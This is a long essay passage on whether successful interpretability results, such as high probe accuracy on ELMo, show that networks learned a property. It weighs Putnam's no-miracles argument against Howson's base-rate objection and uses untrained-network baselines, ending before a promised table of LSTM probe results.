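# The no-miracles argument for interpretability results and the base-rate objection to it

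## The argument from success and why base rates matter

Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside neural networks. Much of their evidence consists of successes, in which a method that should work only if the network contains a certain thing does work. One example involves ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a simple classifier to tell from those numbers whether a word was a singular noun, a plural noun or one of 43 other parts of speech. The classifier was right for 97.2 percent of words.

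ELMo was trained only on text, without part-of-speech labels. A natural conclusion is that it learned some grammar on its own, since it would otherwise be an odd coincidence for the numbers to match linguists' categories so well. Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning the no-miracles argument. They have debated it since the 1970s, mostly over whether successful scientific theories are true. A well-known objection is that it ignores base rates, meaning how common true claims were in the first place. In interpretability, researchers can test this objection by running the same method on a network that has learned nothing and checking whether it succeeds there too.

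### The networks and the methods

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. A language model has a separate vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for each word or word fragment at each layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these vectors contain information beyond the model's predictions of the next word, which is one reason to study them.

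A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls the basic idea simple. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the language model, saves the activations, trains the classifier to predict the labels from them, and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes one score per label, $Ah + b$, from an activation vector $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only $A$ and $b$. Hewitt and Liang trained their linear probe on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a body of English text with hand-checked grammatical labels. High accuracy can therefore come from the activations or from what the probe learned from tens of thousands of labelled sentences, and the accuracy figure alone does not separate the two.

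A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activation vectors. In a common form, an encoder maps an activation vector $h$ to $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder reconstructs $h$ as $\hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$. The vector $z$ is usually much longer than $h$, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any given input, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active, and if those texts have something in common, such as a concern with legal contracts, they often treat the latent as a feature of the model. The method counts as successful when many of its latents can be described this way.

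A network's weights are random before training begins, and researchers can also make a random network by scrambling the weights of a trained one. This network has the same architecture as the trained one and still produces different activations for different sentences. Researchers can therefore fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder to its activations exactly as they would for the trained network, and whatever they find cannot be a result of the network's training.

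### Encoded, learned, used

People use results like the ELMo one to support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that part of speech is *encoded*, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. A stronger claim is that it is *learned*, meaning that training put it there. A still stronger claim is that it is *used*, meaning that the model's output depends on it.

Probing gives direct evidence only that a property is encoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives a good example of a gap between encoding and use in language models that have to count how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes recovered the count with accuracy above 80 percent at most layers, and the earlier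 layers encoded the correct count even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. At the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its next word, probe accuracy dropped below 80 percent. Someone who saw only the probe results from the earlier layers would have expected the model to count better than it did.

To show that a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which deletes the information associated with a property and measures the change in behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that ordinary probe accuracy does not correlate with how much a property matters to the task. Interventions can also provide evidence of use. *Probe with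 Participation Trophies* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found a direction in the activations for verbal uncertainty. Shifting the activations along it changed how much uncertainty the model expressed, and the researchers could reduce its confident false statements.

A network can encode a property without having learned it. Even an untrained network may well encode part of speech. Suppose each word enters the network as a random vector that stays the same every time the word appears. The vectors have nothing to do with grammar, but the one for "table" differs from the one for "eat", so a probe that sees enough labelled examples can learn which vectors go with nouns and which with verbs. Hewitt and Liang point out that, more generally, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input.

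When a probe finds part of speech in such a network, the result is correct if the claim is that the network encodes part of speech, but a false positive if the claim is that training put it there. Probing in general therefore has no false-positive rate. The rate depends on both the method and the claim, so a paper that reports one without stating the claim leaves out information needed to interpret it.

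The choice of a null model, the system or procedure that shows what results to expect if the claim were false, also depends on which claim is being tested. An untrained network is the obvious null model for *learned*, because it has learned nothing. It is a bad choice for *encoded*, for the reason just given. It is an awkward choice for *used*, because its outputs do depend on its activations, although nobody would describe it as performing the task.

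### Putnam's argument and Howson's objection

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here means, roughly, that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the unobservable things they mention exist. Bastianelli, in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, traces the sentence through Putnam's later work. In 1978 Putnam said that success consists of correct predictions and control over our environment, and in 2012 he restated the original with "scientific realism" in place of "realism". Supporters of the argument cite examples such as quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to believe a theory could do that by luck.

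Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sets the argument out in steps, which in slightly shortened form run:

1. If a theory is not approximately true, its success is very unlikely.
2. If a theory is approximately true, its success is very likely.
3. So if a theory is successful, it is probably approximately true.
4. Our best theories are successful.
5. So our best theories are probably approximately true.

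The reasoning about ELMo has the same form. If training had not put part of speech into the activations, a probe would be very unlikely to reach 97 percent, but if it had, we would expect a result of about 97 percent. The probe did reach 97 percent, so training probably put part of speech there. Some interpretability researchers borrow the argument explicitly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, applies Putnam's argument by name to explanations of neural networks.

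In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, and he compared the inference to a mistake people make about medical tests. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives an example. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test catches everyone who has it but wrongly flags 5 percent of those who do not. Among a thousand people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2 percent, chance of being ill. The mistake is to think the chance is 95 percent. Magnus and Callender cite a 1978 study in which physicians made this mistake too.

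The test in this case is a good one, since a positive result is very unlikely in a healthy person and certain in a sick one. The analogues of steps 1 and 2 therefore hold, but the analogue of step 3 is still false. The inference leaves out the base rate, the share of people who had the disease before anyone was tested. For theories, the base rate is the share of candidates that are approximately true. In a pessimistic case that Dyck works through, one candidate theory in a thousand is true, true theories succeed 95 percent of the time, and false ones succeed 5 percent of the time. A successful theory then has a probability of about 0.019 of being true. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent and letting every true theory succeed raises that probability only to about 0.09.

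Howson (2013) repeated the charge in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* and rejected an attempt to rescue the argument from it. Other philosophers have since answered him.

Magnus and Callender accept the objection and ask which arguments it applies to. They distinguish wholesale arguments, which try to establish the truth of all or most of our best theories, from retail arguments about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos. The no-miracles argument is wholesale, so it needs a base rate for the whole population of theories. Nobody has this base rate, because we cannot even list the theories that scientists have considered, let alone mark which were true. Restricting the count to theories that mature sciences profess would not help, since scientists adopted those theories largely for their success. A sample of them would show nearly universal success whether or not success had anything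 to do with truth.

Magnus and Callender present the objection as a dilemma. If realists have some independent way of knowing that most current theories are true, they do not need the no-miracles argument. If they don't, they have to assume a high base rate, which their opponents dispute. This assumption is easy to make without noticing. In one formal version of the argument that Magnus and Callender give, the premises are that a current theory is likely to be successful (0.9), that a true theory is likely to be successful (0.95) and that a false one is not (0.05). These premises give a probability of 0.997 that a successful theory is true. But the three numbers are consistent only if about 94 percent of the theories were true to begin with, so the argument assumes most of its conclusion.

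Retail arguments are less vulnerable to the base-rate objection. In the medical case, doctors may know from other sources how common the disease is in a given group, or they may find the pathogen under a microscope and stop relying on the test. Physicists came to believe in atoms in the early twentieth century because of particular theories and experiments on Brownian motion, and nobody argued that atomistic theories are usually true. Magnus and Callender admit that the difference between wholesale and retail arguments is one of degree, but they think the arguments worth having are towards the retail end, where people can find the relevant rates independently.

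Interpretability has both wholesale and retail arguments. One wholesale argument is that probes reveal what language models have learned because probes usually succeed. It has the same problem as before, since nobody has a list of all the claims one might test with a probe or knows what proportion of them are true. The claim that training put part of speech into the first layer of ELMo is retail. A researcher can check it by examining ELMo, the probe, the Penn Treebank, and what happens when ELMo's weights are random.

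### Two ways of ignoring base rates

Bayes' theorem shows which quantities matter. Write $C$ for the claim, for example that training put a property into the activations, and $S$ for the success. Then

$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C) + P(S \mid \neg C)\,(1 - P(C))}$$

Here $P(C)$ is the base rate, which serves as the prior probability of the claim. $P(S \mid C)$ is the probability of a success if the claim is true, and $P(S \mid \neg C)$, the false-positive rate, is the probability of a success if the claim is false. $P(C \mid S)$ is the posterior probability, the probability that the claim is true given the success. In the theorem, a success either occurs or does not, but a probe's accuracy is a number, so researchers have to choose a threshold beforehand, such as 95 percent, above which the accuracy counts as a success.

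Suppose a method succeeds on 90 percent of true claims. The base rates and false-positive rates below are illustrative but not far-fetched. A researcher who scans thousands of units for one that tracks some topic is testing mostly false claims, so a base rate of 0.02 would be unsurprising. For a single claim that earlier work had made plausible, 0.5 might be fair.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | True claims that succeed, per 1,000 tested | False claims that succeed, per 1,000 tested | Posterior |
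|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 18 | 49 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 450 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 450 | 300 | 0.60 |

The posterior is the share of successful claims that are true. With a base rate of 0.02 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, it is 18 out of 67. This is a milder form of Howson's situation, in which the method is good but most of the claims that succeed are false, because so few of the claims tested were true. If the base rate is 0.5 instead, the same result from the same method deserves a good deal of trust. But if the false-positive rate then rises to 0.6, the posterior falls to 0.60, which is not much higher than the base rate.

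People loosely call two different mistakes "ignoring base rates". One is to leave out the prior. Someone who does this takes a false-positive rate of 0.05 for the probability that the claim is false, and so reports 95 percent confidence that it is true. That figure happens to be nearly right when the base rate is 0.5, but it is far too high when the base rate is 0.02. This is the mistake in the medical example and the one Howson finds in Putnam's argument.

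The other mistake is to assume, without measuring it, that false positives are rare. Someone can make this mistake even with a reasonable prior. They start from 0.5, put it into Bayes' theorem with a false-positive rate of 0.05, and get 0.95. If the method would have succeeded on 60 percent of false claims, the right answer was 0.60, and more care about the prior would not have revealed the error. This assumption is step 1 of the no-miracles argument. It is also the part of the ELMo reasoning that seems to need the least support, because "it would be an odd coincidence otherwise" sounds like an observation but is an estimate of $P(S \mid \neg C)$.

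Even Magnus and Callender blur the prior probability of a hypothesis with the false-positive rate. One of their examples of a retail argument that handles base rates properly is the discovery of the W particle, a carrier of the weak nuclear force. Physicists saw events that matched what theory predicted for the particle, and they had to ask how often background processes would produce events that looked the same. They could estimate this from well-tested theories of those processes. Magnus and Callender call this frequency a base rate, but in Bayes' theorem it belongs with $P(S \mid \neg C)$, because it concerns how often the signal appears when there is no W particle. It is not the prior probability that the particle exists.

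A puzzle by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, which Dyck discusses at length, separates the two more clearly. A witness to a night-time accident says that the cab involved was blue. In the city, 15 percent of cabs are blue and the rest are green. When tested in similar light, the witness identifies the colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is about 41 percent, because most cabs are green and she has more chances to mistake a green cab for a blue one. Most people who hear the problem answer 80 percent. The 15 percent comes from counting cabs and the 80 percent from testing the witness, so a court that had only counted the cabs would not know how reliable she was.

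The false-positive rate affects how much further successes can support a claim. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after a success are the prior odds multiplied by $P(S \mid C) / P(S \mid \neg C)$. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, that ratio is 18, so even a claim with a base rate of 0.02 reaches a probability of about 0.87 after two independent successes. With a false-positive rate of 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, and it takes eight independent successes to raise the odds at least as much as one does at the lower rate. Successes in interpretability are seldom independent, since whatever lets a probe succeed on one random network will probably let it succeed on the next property and the next layer. If the method succeeds on false claims as often as on true ones, the ratio is 1 and a success does not change the odds, whatever the prior.

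Experiments on untrained networks help test the assumption that false positives are rare, but they do not supply a prior. A researcher applies the same method, with the same threshold, to a network for which the claim "training put this property here" is false. The proportion of successes estimates $P(S \mid \neg C)$. However, random weights are only one way for the claim to be false, and a network that has learned a great deal, but not the property in question, might produce false positives at a different rate. Stathis Psillos, whose defence of the no-miracles argument Dyck examines, raises a similar worry about the witness. On a real street she may know that most cabs are green, and her error rate there may differ from her error rate in the test.

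The history of science has a counterpart to these experiments. Larry Laudan, a critic of realism, collected theories that succeeded in their day but turned out to be false, such as the caloric theory of heat. Magnus and Callender read him as arguing that $P(S \mid \neg T)$, the probability that a false theory succeeds, is higher than realists think. Realists tend to reply by tightening the definition of success, for instance by counting only novel predictions, which lowers that probability. Interpretability researchers can do the same by counting a probe as successful only if it does clearly better on the trained network than on a random one. They can also find cases more easily than Laudan could. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone will find enough theories that both sides accept as successful but false, given how much controversy a handful of them has caused. Making another untrained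 network takes only a new random seed, nobody disputes that it has learned nothing, and interpretability methods often succeed on such networks.

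## A published no-miracles argument for mechanistic explanations

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set out a no-miracles argument for interpretability in an appendix to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, what algorithm a network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a valid explanation of this kind must refer to things that exist in the network. If it mentions a feature for legal contracts, the network must have one, just as an explanation that appeals to atoms is wrong if there are no atoms. But researchers cannot see features directly, and it is unclear whether any test could show that a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Putnam's argument to get around this problem, applying it once to networks and once to researchers' explanations of them.

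### From a successful network to real representations

Applied to networks, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Well-trained networks predict data they have never seen with extraordinary accuracy.
2. If their representations and computations did not correspond, at least approximately, to things and laws in the world, this accuracy would be a miracle.
3. An ordinary explanation of the accuracy is better than a miraculous one.
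4. So these networks probably contain representations of real things, and their computations are a useful guide to the structure of the task.

The network takes the place of the scientific theory. Like a theory, it condenses a large body of data and yields predictions about new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite networks that classify images, play Go, model language and write code.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow their definition of a representation from Jacqueline Harding, who sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe could predict the property from it. The model must use that information, so that removing it would make the model worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent. If a researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into the model's processing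 of an input that lacks it, the model should become more likely to treat the second input as having it. The first condition corresponds to *encoded* and the second to *used*. The definition doesn't require training to have put the property there, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that networks learn their representations.

Premise 1 excludes some cases in which a network might succeed without representing anything. An untrained network predicts nothing well, so the argument does not imply that it has representations. A network trained on randomized data may memorize it but will not generalize to new examples. Premise 2 is harder to defend for a network that relies on shortcuts that happen to work on the available test data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge in a footnote that some models may have memorized answers or may use collections of faulty heuristics. They do not estimate how often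 such models predict well, the false-positive rate that premise 2 assumes is low.

Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, made a similar argument in 2024 about AI systems that scientists use. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a competition that compared predictions with structures found by experiment, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Rowbottom and his co-authors find it far less plausible that AlphaFold 2 would do this well if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by violating the geometry that any physical structure must obey.

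A network does not consist of sentences, so it is odd to call it true or false. Rowbottom and his co-authors therefore replace truth with accuracy, a property that maps can also have. They also judge the system as a whole. When Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence in 1846, he relied on Newton's laws and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is far from true. His success did not show that each of his assumptions was right. Similarly, the success of AlphaFold 2 may support the accuracy of the system overall without supporting the accuracy of any particular part, which is usually what interpretability researchers want to know about.

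Rowbottom and his co-authors claim only that the argument about AI systems is as good as the standard argument about scientific theories. They do not claim that either is sound, and they point out that an opponent of realism could use the comparison against the standard argument. Someone who finds it absurd that AlphaFold 2 accurately represents proteins would have a reason to reject Putnam's argument too. Even if the argument works, it does not establish how the network represents proteins, so a researcher who proposes an account of this needs separate evidence.

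### From predicted activations to a faithful explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has an ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, describing the computations over learned representations that the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at each stage, so the intermediate values it gives for every layer should be close to the network's activations there. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. Two programs can sort any list into the same order by different methods, so a description of one would be behaviourally faithful to the other but not explanatorily faithful.

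Researchers can't directly compare their explanations with the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument again and call the combined argument NMA². The argument about networks gives them reason to think that an ur-explanation exists. The second argument concerns a researcher's explanation that meets two conditions: it predicts the relevant information in the activations very well at each layer, and interventions show that these activations are representations in Harding's sense. It would be highly coincidental if explanations routinely met both conditions without being approximately right, so an explanation that meets them probably corresponds, at least approximately, to the ur-explanation.

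Their example of such an explanation is a 2023 account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They concede that some other mechanistic explanations are less successful layer by layer. When researchers substitute one of these for the part of the model it describes, the model's performance changes by more than a trivial amount.

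Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete trace of its calculation on a given input, which reproduces the activations exactly but doesn't help anyone understand them. They want explanations to be compact as well as accurate. Compactness also matters for the no-miracles argument. A match is surprising only if a false explanation would have had a real chance of failing to match, and an explanation with many adjustable parts might match only because a researcher fitted it to the activations.

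The researcher also has to decide how close a match counts as a success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept elsewhere in the paper that people interpret a network only to some level of precision, and that both the level and the way they measure it depend on what they want the explanation for. More false explanations will pass a looser standard, so there is no single false-positive rate for "predicts the activations well".

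Two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's footnotes bear on base rates. In one, they say that the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have given a formal version of the no-miracles argument that avoids the base-rate fallacy found in an earlier version. The other concerns hypothesis tests for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as performing a task. They think that passing such a test at an appropriate significance level is a reason to believe that an explanation is faithful, but they concede that the levels researchers use in practice might provide much too weak evidence. A significance level limits the rate of false positives, so this concession concerns the premise that success would be a coincidence if the explanation were not faithful.

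### Getting a base rate from a success rate

Dawid and Hartmann (2018) agree with Howson that one form of the no-miracles argument ignores the base rate. In that form, someone picks out a theory because it succeeded and infers that it is probably true. But Putnam wrote about the success of science, which Dawid and Hartmann take to mean that theories in mature sciences often succeed. They argue that this frequency of success is further evidence, which limits how low the base rate can be.

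Let $R$ be the observation that a certain fraction of the tested theories in a research field succeeded. Dawid and Hartmann treat a new theory from the field as a random draw, so its probability of success, $P(S \mid R)$, is equal to that fraction. Write $T$ for the claim that the theory is approximately true. Since the theory is either approximately true or not,

$$P(S \mid R) = P(S \mid T, R)\,P(T \mid R) + P(S \mid \neg T, R)\,(1 - P(T \mid R))$$

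Solving this for $P(T \mid R)$ gives

$$P(T \mid R) = \frac{P(S \mid R) - P(S \mid \neg T, R)}{P(S \mid T, R) - P(S \mid \neg T, R)}$$

So the base rate is (success rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate), where the true-positive rate is the probability that a true theory succeeds.

Rowbottom and his co-authors give an example in which 30 percent of all theories succeed, including 90 percent of true theories and 10 percent of false ones. The base rate of true theories is $(0.3 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.25$. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, while 750 are false and 75 of those succeed. Of the 300 successful theories, 225 are true, so a successful theory has a 0.75 probability of being true. The no-miracles argument works in this example even though most theories in the field fail.

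The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table keeps the success rate at 0.3 and the true-positive rate at 0.9.

| False-positive rate | Base rate | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

As the false-positive rate approaches the success rate, false theories account for more of the successes, and when the two rates are equal, they account for all of them. If the false-positive rate is higher than the success rate, the formula gives a negative base rate, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

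Small errors matter more the closer the success rate is to the false-positive rate. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.25 and the success rate of 0.3 comes from 30 successes in 100 tests. The real success rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.39. At the top of that range, a successful theory has about an even chance of being true. Near the bottom, the success rate is below the false-positive rate and the formula gives an impossible answer.

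Dawid and Hartmann also calculate how high the success rate must be for a successful theory to be more likely true than false. If true theories always succeed and the false-positive rate is $f$, the success rate must exceed $2f/(1+f)$, which is about $2f$ when $f$ is small. This threshold is 0.18 for $f = 0.1$, which is not very demanding, but it rises to 0.75 for $f = 0.6$.

The formula shows how an argument about a population of theories can avoid Howson's objection, but not that NMA² avoids it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a single successful explanation, which is the form of the argument that Dawid and Hartmann think Howson refuted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may have a frequency in mind when they say that it would be miraculous for successful explanations to be "routinely" wrong, but they do not give one. To use Dawid and Hartmann's defence, they would need to know how often mechanistic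 explanations pass their test and how often false ones do.

Dawid and Hartmann use a lottery to explain why the failures matter. Suppose someone wins a lottery with a million numbers and one draw, and an observer accuses the winner of fraud because the chance of winning honestly was one in a million. If all the tickets were sold, this is a bad argument, since somebody had to win. If only ten tickets were sold, it was very unlikely that anyone would win, and the accusation deserves attention. If the prior probability of fraud is 1 percent and fraud guarantees a win, the probability of fraud stays at 1 percent in the first case and rises to about 99.9 percent in the second. The winner's ticket is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart without finding out how many tickets were sold.

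### Objections and other replies

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, criticizes the random-draw assumption. He asks why the success of some theories should make us expect a new theory to succeed merely because it has the same subject. He imagines a group of ancient Greek weather forecasters who have been somewhat successful. If an unknown forecaster joined them, we would want to know about her methods before expecting her to do as well. The problem is worse if success means predicting something new, because a new theory then has to succeed where it departs from the old ones. General relativity could have made false predictions wherever it differed from Newton's theory, however well Newton's theory had done elsewhere.

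Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, replies that this is ordinary statistical inference. Someone who knows nothing about a theory except its field should set its chance of success equal to their best estimate of the success rate in that field. Each new result then changes the estimate. Suppose I think the success rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. My estimate for the next theory is then 0.5. If that theory succeeds, the probability that the rate is 0.8 should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises my estimate for the following theory to 0.68. If it fails, the estimate falls to 0.32. General relativity's rivals might have had a good estimated chance of success before anyone tested them, and their failures would then have lowered the estimate for later theories without showing that the original estimate was unreasonable.

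Nyström accepts that we should stop treating a theory as a random draw if we know something relevant about it. But he thinks a critic has to produce this information, since the mere possibility that the theory differs from the others is not an objection. Information about a new theory could also raise its chance of success, for instance if science has generally been improving.

Boge also objects that theories in a field may contradict each other. Suppose the theories fall into five equal groups, and no two theories from different groups can both be approximately true. Then at most 20 percent are approximately true. If the true-positive rate is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, at most 26 percent of the theories should succeed. But we might find that half of them do, in which case the formula gives an impossible base rate of 50 percent. Boge discusses nuclear physics, where successful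 models make contradictory assumptions about how strongly the particles in a nucleus interact.

Nyström agrees with the calculation but not with Boge's conclusion that it is a reason not to use past success rates. He says it may be better to admit that false theories succeed more often than we thought. In the example, if 20 percent of theories are true and half of all theories succeed, the false-positive rate must be 0.4, and a successful theory has only a 36 percent chance of being true. Dawid and Hartmann can accept this, because they set out to show that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises and leave realists to defend the premises. But anyone who wants to rely on the argument also needs its premises to be true.

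Two other replies question whether the base rate of all theories is relevant. Devitt (2019), in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, takes the argument to be only about well-established current theories. The theory of atoms, for example, would not have counted in the nineteenth century, when many scientists treated it as only a useful instrument. On this view, the base rate should not include the many theories that scientists considered and dropped.

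Magnus and Callender's point about the theories that mature sciences profess also applies to this restriction, since theories usually become established by succeeding. If scientists admit a theory to the group only after it succeeds, the true-positive and false-positive rates within the group are both 1, and Dawid and Hartmann's formula divides zero by zero.

The base-rate objection assumes that we draw a theory at random from the population, as we might pick a patient at random. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, denies that we can assume this about the theories scientists hold. According to Nyström, she takes the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists tend to select true theories. Boge and Dyck both answer that this leaves open how low the base rate might be. If selection made true theories ten times as common but only one theory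 in a million was true to begin with, only about one in a hundred thousand of the selected theories would be true.

Stathis Psillos objects to asking for a prior probability at all. He admits that realists cannot easily supply one. They cannot measure how many theories are true, because people do not agree precisely enough on what counts as a theory, a success or an approximate truth. He considers assigning equal probabilities for lack of a reason to do otherwise, but soon abandons the idea. He also rejects Howson's suggestion that people use their own degrees of belief, because realism should not depend on personal opinion. Howson replied that prior probabilities need not be subjective, and that without any probabilities it is hard to say what it means to believe in realism.

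But Psillos cannot leave the prior out. As Dyck notes about the medical test, nobody can answer correctly without knowing how common the disease is. Dyck therefore thinks trying to count theories may be the best option available, even though realists and their opponents will struggle to agree on which theories to include.

In a probabilistic reconstruction of the argument, Jan Sprenger concluded in 2016 that its force depends on the discipline, and especially on how stable theories in that discipline have been. If theories have survived decades of attempts to replace them, their success is better evidence of their truth than it would be in a field where theories change every few years. A defence of the no-miracles argument that works for physics may therefore not work for interpretability, where methods can fall out of favour quickly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*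 (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability.

### Which explanations to count

Applying Dawid and Hartmann's formula to NMA² requires choosing a population of explanations. A mechanistic explanation specifies an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and there are far too many combinations of algorithm and location to test them all. The population might be every explanation researchers have tested on any network, only those for language models, or only those that one method produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not choose among these.

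The choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose researchers have had many successes with small networks that do arithmetic and few with large language models. Counting them together would give a high success rate, which someone might use to support an explanation of a large model. Boge's worry about the new forecaster applies here, and it meets Nyström's condition for being taken seriously because the critic can point to a specific difference between the networks. A large model does many things at once, and a simple algorithm may describe its activations much less well.

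For some automated methods, a complete count is easy. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder can generate a description of every latent, score them all and report how many pass and how many fail. Suppose 60 percent of the latents pass for a trained network, 50 percent pass for an untrained one, and 90 percent of latents that reflect something learned would pass. If the untrained network gives the right false-positive rate, then 25 percent of the trained network's latents reflect something learned. The example from Rowbottom and his co-authors has the same base rate, but there a pass means a 75 percent chance of being right. Here a latent that passes has only a 37.5 percent chance of reflecting something learned, because half of the latents that reflect nothing learned also pass.

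Attempts are harder to count when people develop explanations by hand. A researcher may try several ideas about how a model does subtraction before finding one that works, and then publish only that one. Readers don't see the failed attempts, so they can't judge how likely it was that one would succeed by chance. Even public reports of setbacks may not help much. Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they had changed their minds about a method, but the announcement by itself doesn't include how many explanations they had tested or how many had failed.

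Unpublished failures can badly distort the result. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 explanations succeed and three quarters of the successful ones are true. If researchers publish all the successes but only one failure in ten, readers will see 300 successes and 70 failures, a success rate of 81 percent. With that rate and the same true-positive and false-positive rates as before, the formula gives a successful explanation a 99 percent chance of being true, when the right figure is still 75 percent. Dawid and Hartmann rely on further testing to settle disagreements about the success rate, but more results will not correct this error if researchers keep publishing them in the same way.

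Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than many people who reason from success. They require an explanation to predict activations at each layer and to hold up under interventions. A stricter test can give stronger support even if many true explanations fail it. Suppose that 25 percent of explanations are true, and that the test passes half of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. About 13 percent of explanations will then pass, and about 94 percent of those will be true. However, few explanations may pass a test this strict, which makes the success rate difficult to estimate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also do not provide a false-positive rate for their test. They cannot assume that it is low just because the test involves interventions, since random networks can pass some causal tests.

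Probe accuracy and interpretability scores are much weaker standards. A probe can succeed at a single layer whether or not the model uses the property. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts where a latent is active, but does not test how the latent affects the model's output. If probes or sparse autoencoders succeed on untrained networks, that weakens the case for any claim about learning that rests on the same kind of success in a trained network. It does not refute NMA², because such successes would not meet its conditions.

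## Grammar probes on untrained sentence encoders

The argument that ELMo learned parts of speech assumes that a probe would seldom succeed on a network that had not learned them. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested probes on networks of the same general type as ELMo, including two with random weights. The probes on the random networks tagged almost 94 percent of words correctly.

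These networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector of activations, the hidden state, after each word. The results below are from 2018 and 2019, and transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling. Researchers still run the same comparison on current models, with mixed results.

### Trained and untrained LSTMs

Zhang and Bowman tested which kind of training teaches a network the most about syntax. They trained LSTMs on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, generating the sentence that follows (skip-thought), and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). All the training text came from the same collection and ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, or 5 million for translation. The strongest model was a bidirectional language model, with one network that reads forwards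 and another that reads backwards. For comparison, Zhang and Bowman used two untrained LSTM encoders with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. The word vectors were also random.

The probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that predicted a tag for each word from the hidden state at that word. Zhang and Bowman used two sets of tags: 45 parts of speech and 1,327 "supertags" from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). Supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours, so a verb with an object gets a different tag from a verb without one. They also calculated the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag, ignoring the rest of the sentence. They then repeated everything with a tenth and a hundredth of the labelled training sentences.

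The table shows accuracy in percent for the first layer of one untrained LSTM and of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The other untrained LSTM scored within about a percentage point of the one shown.

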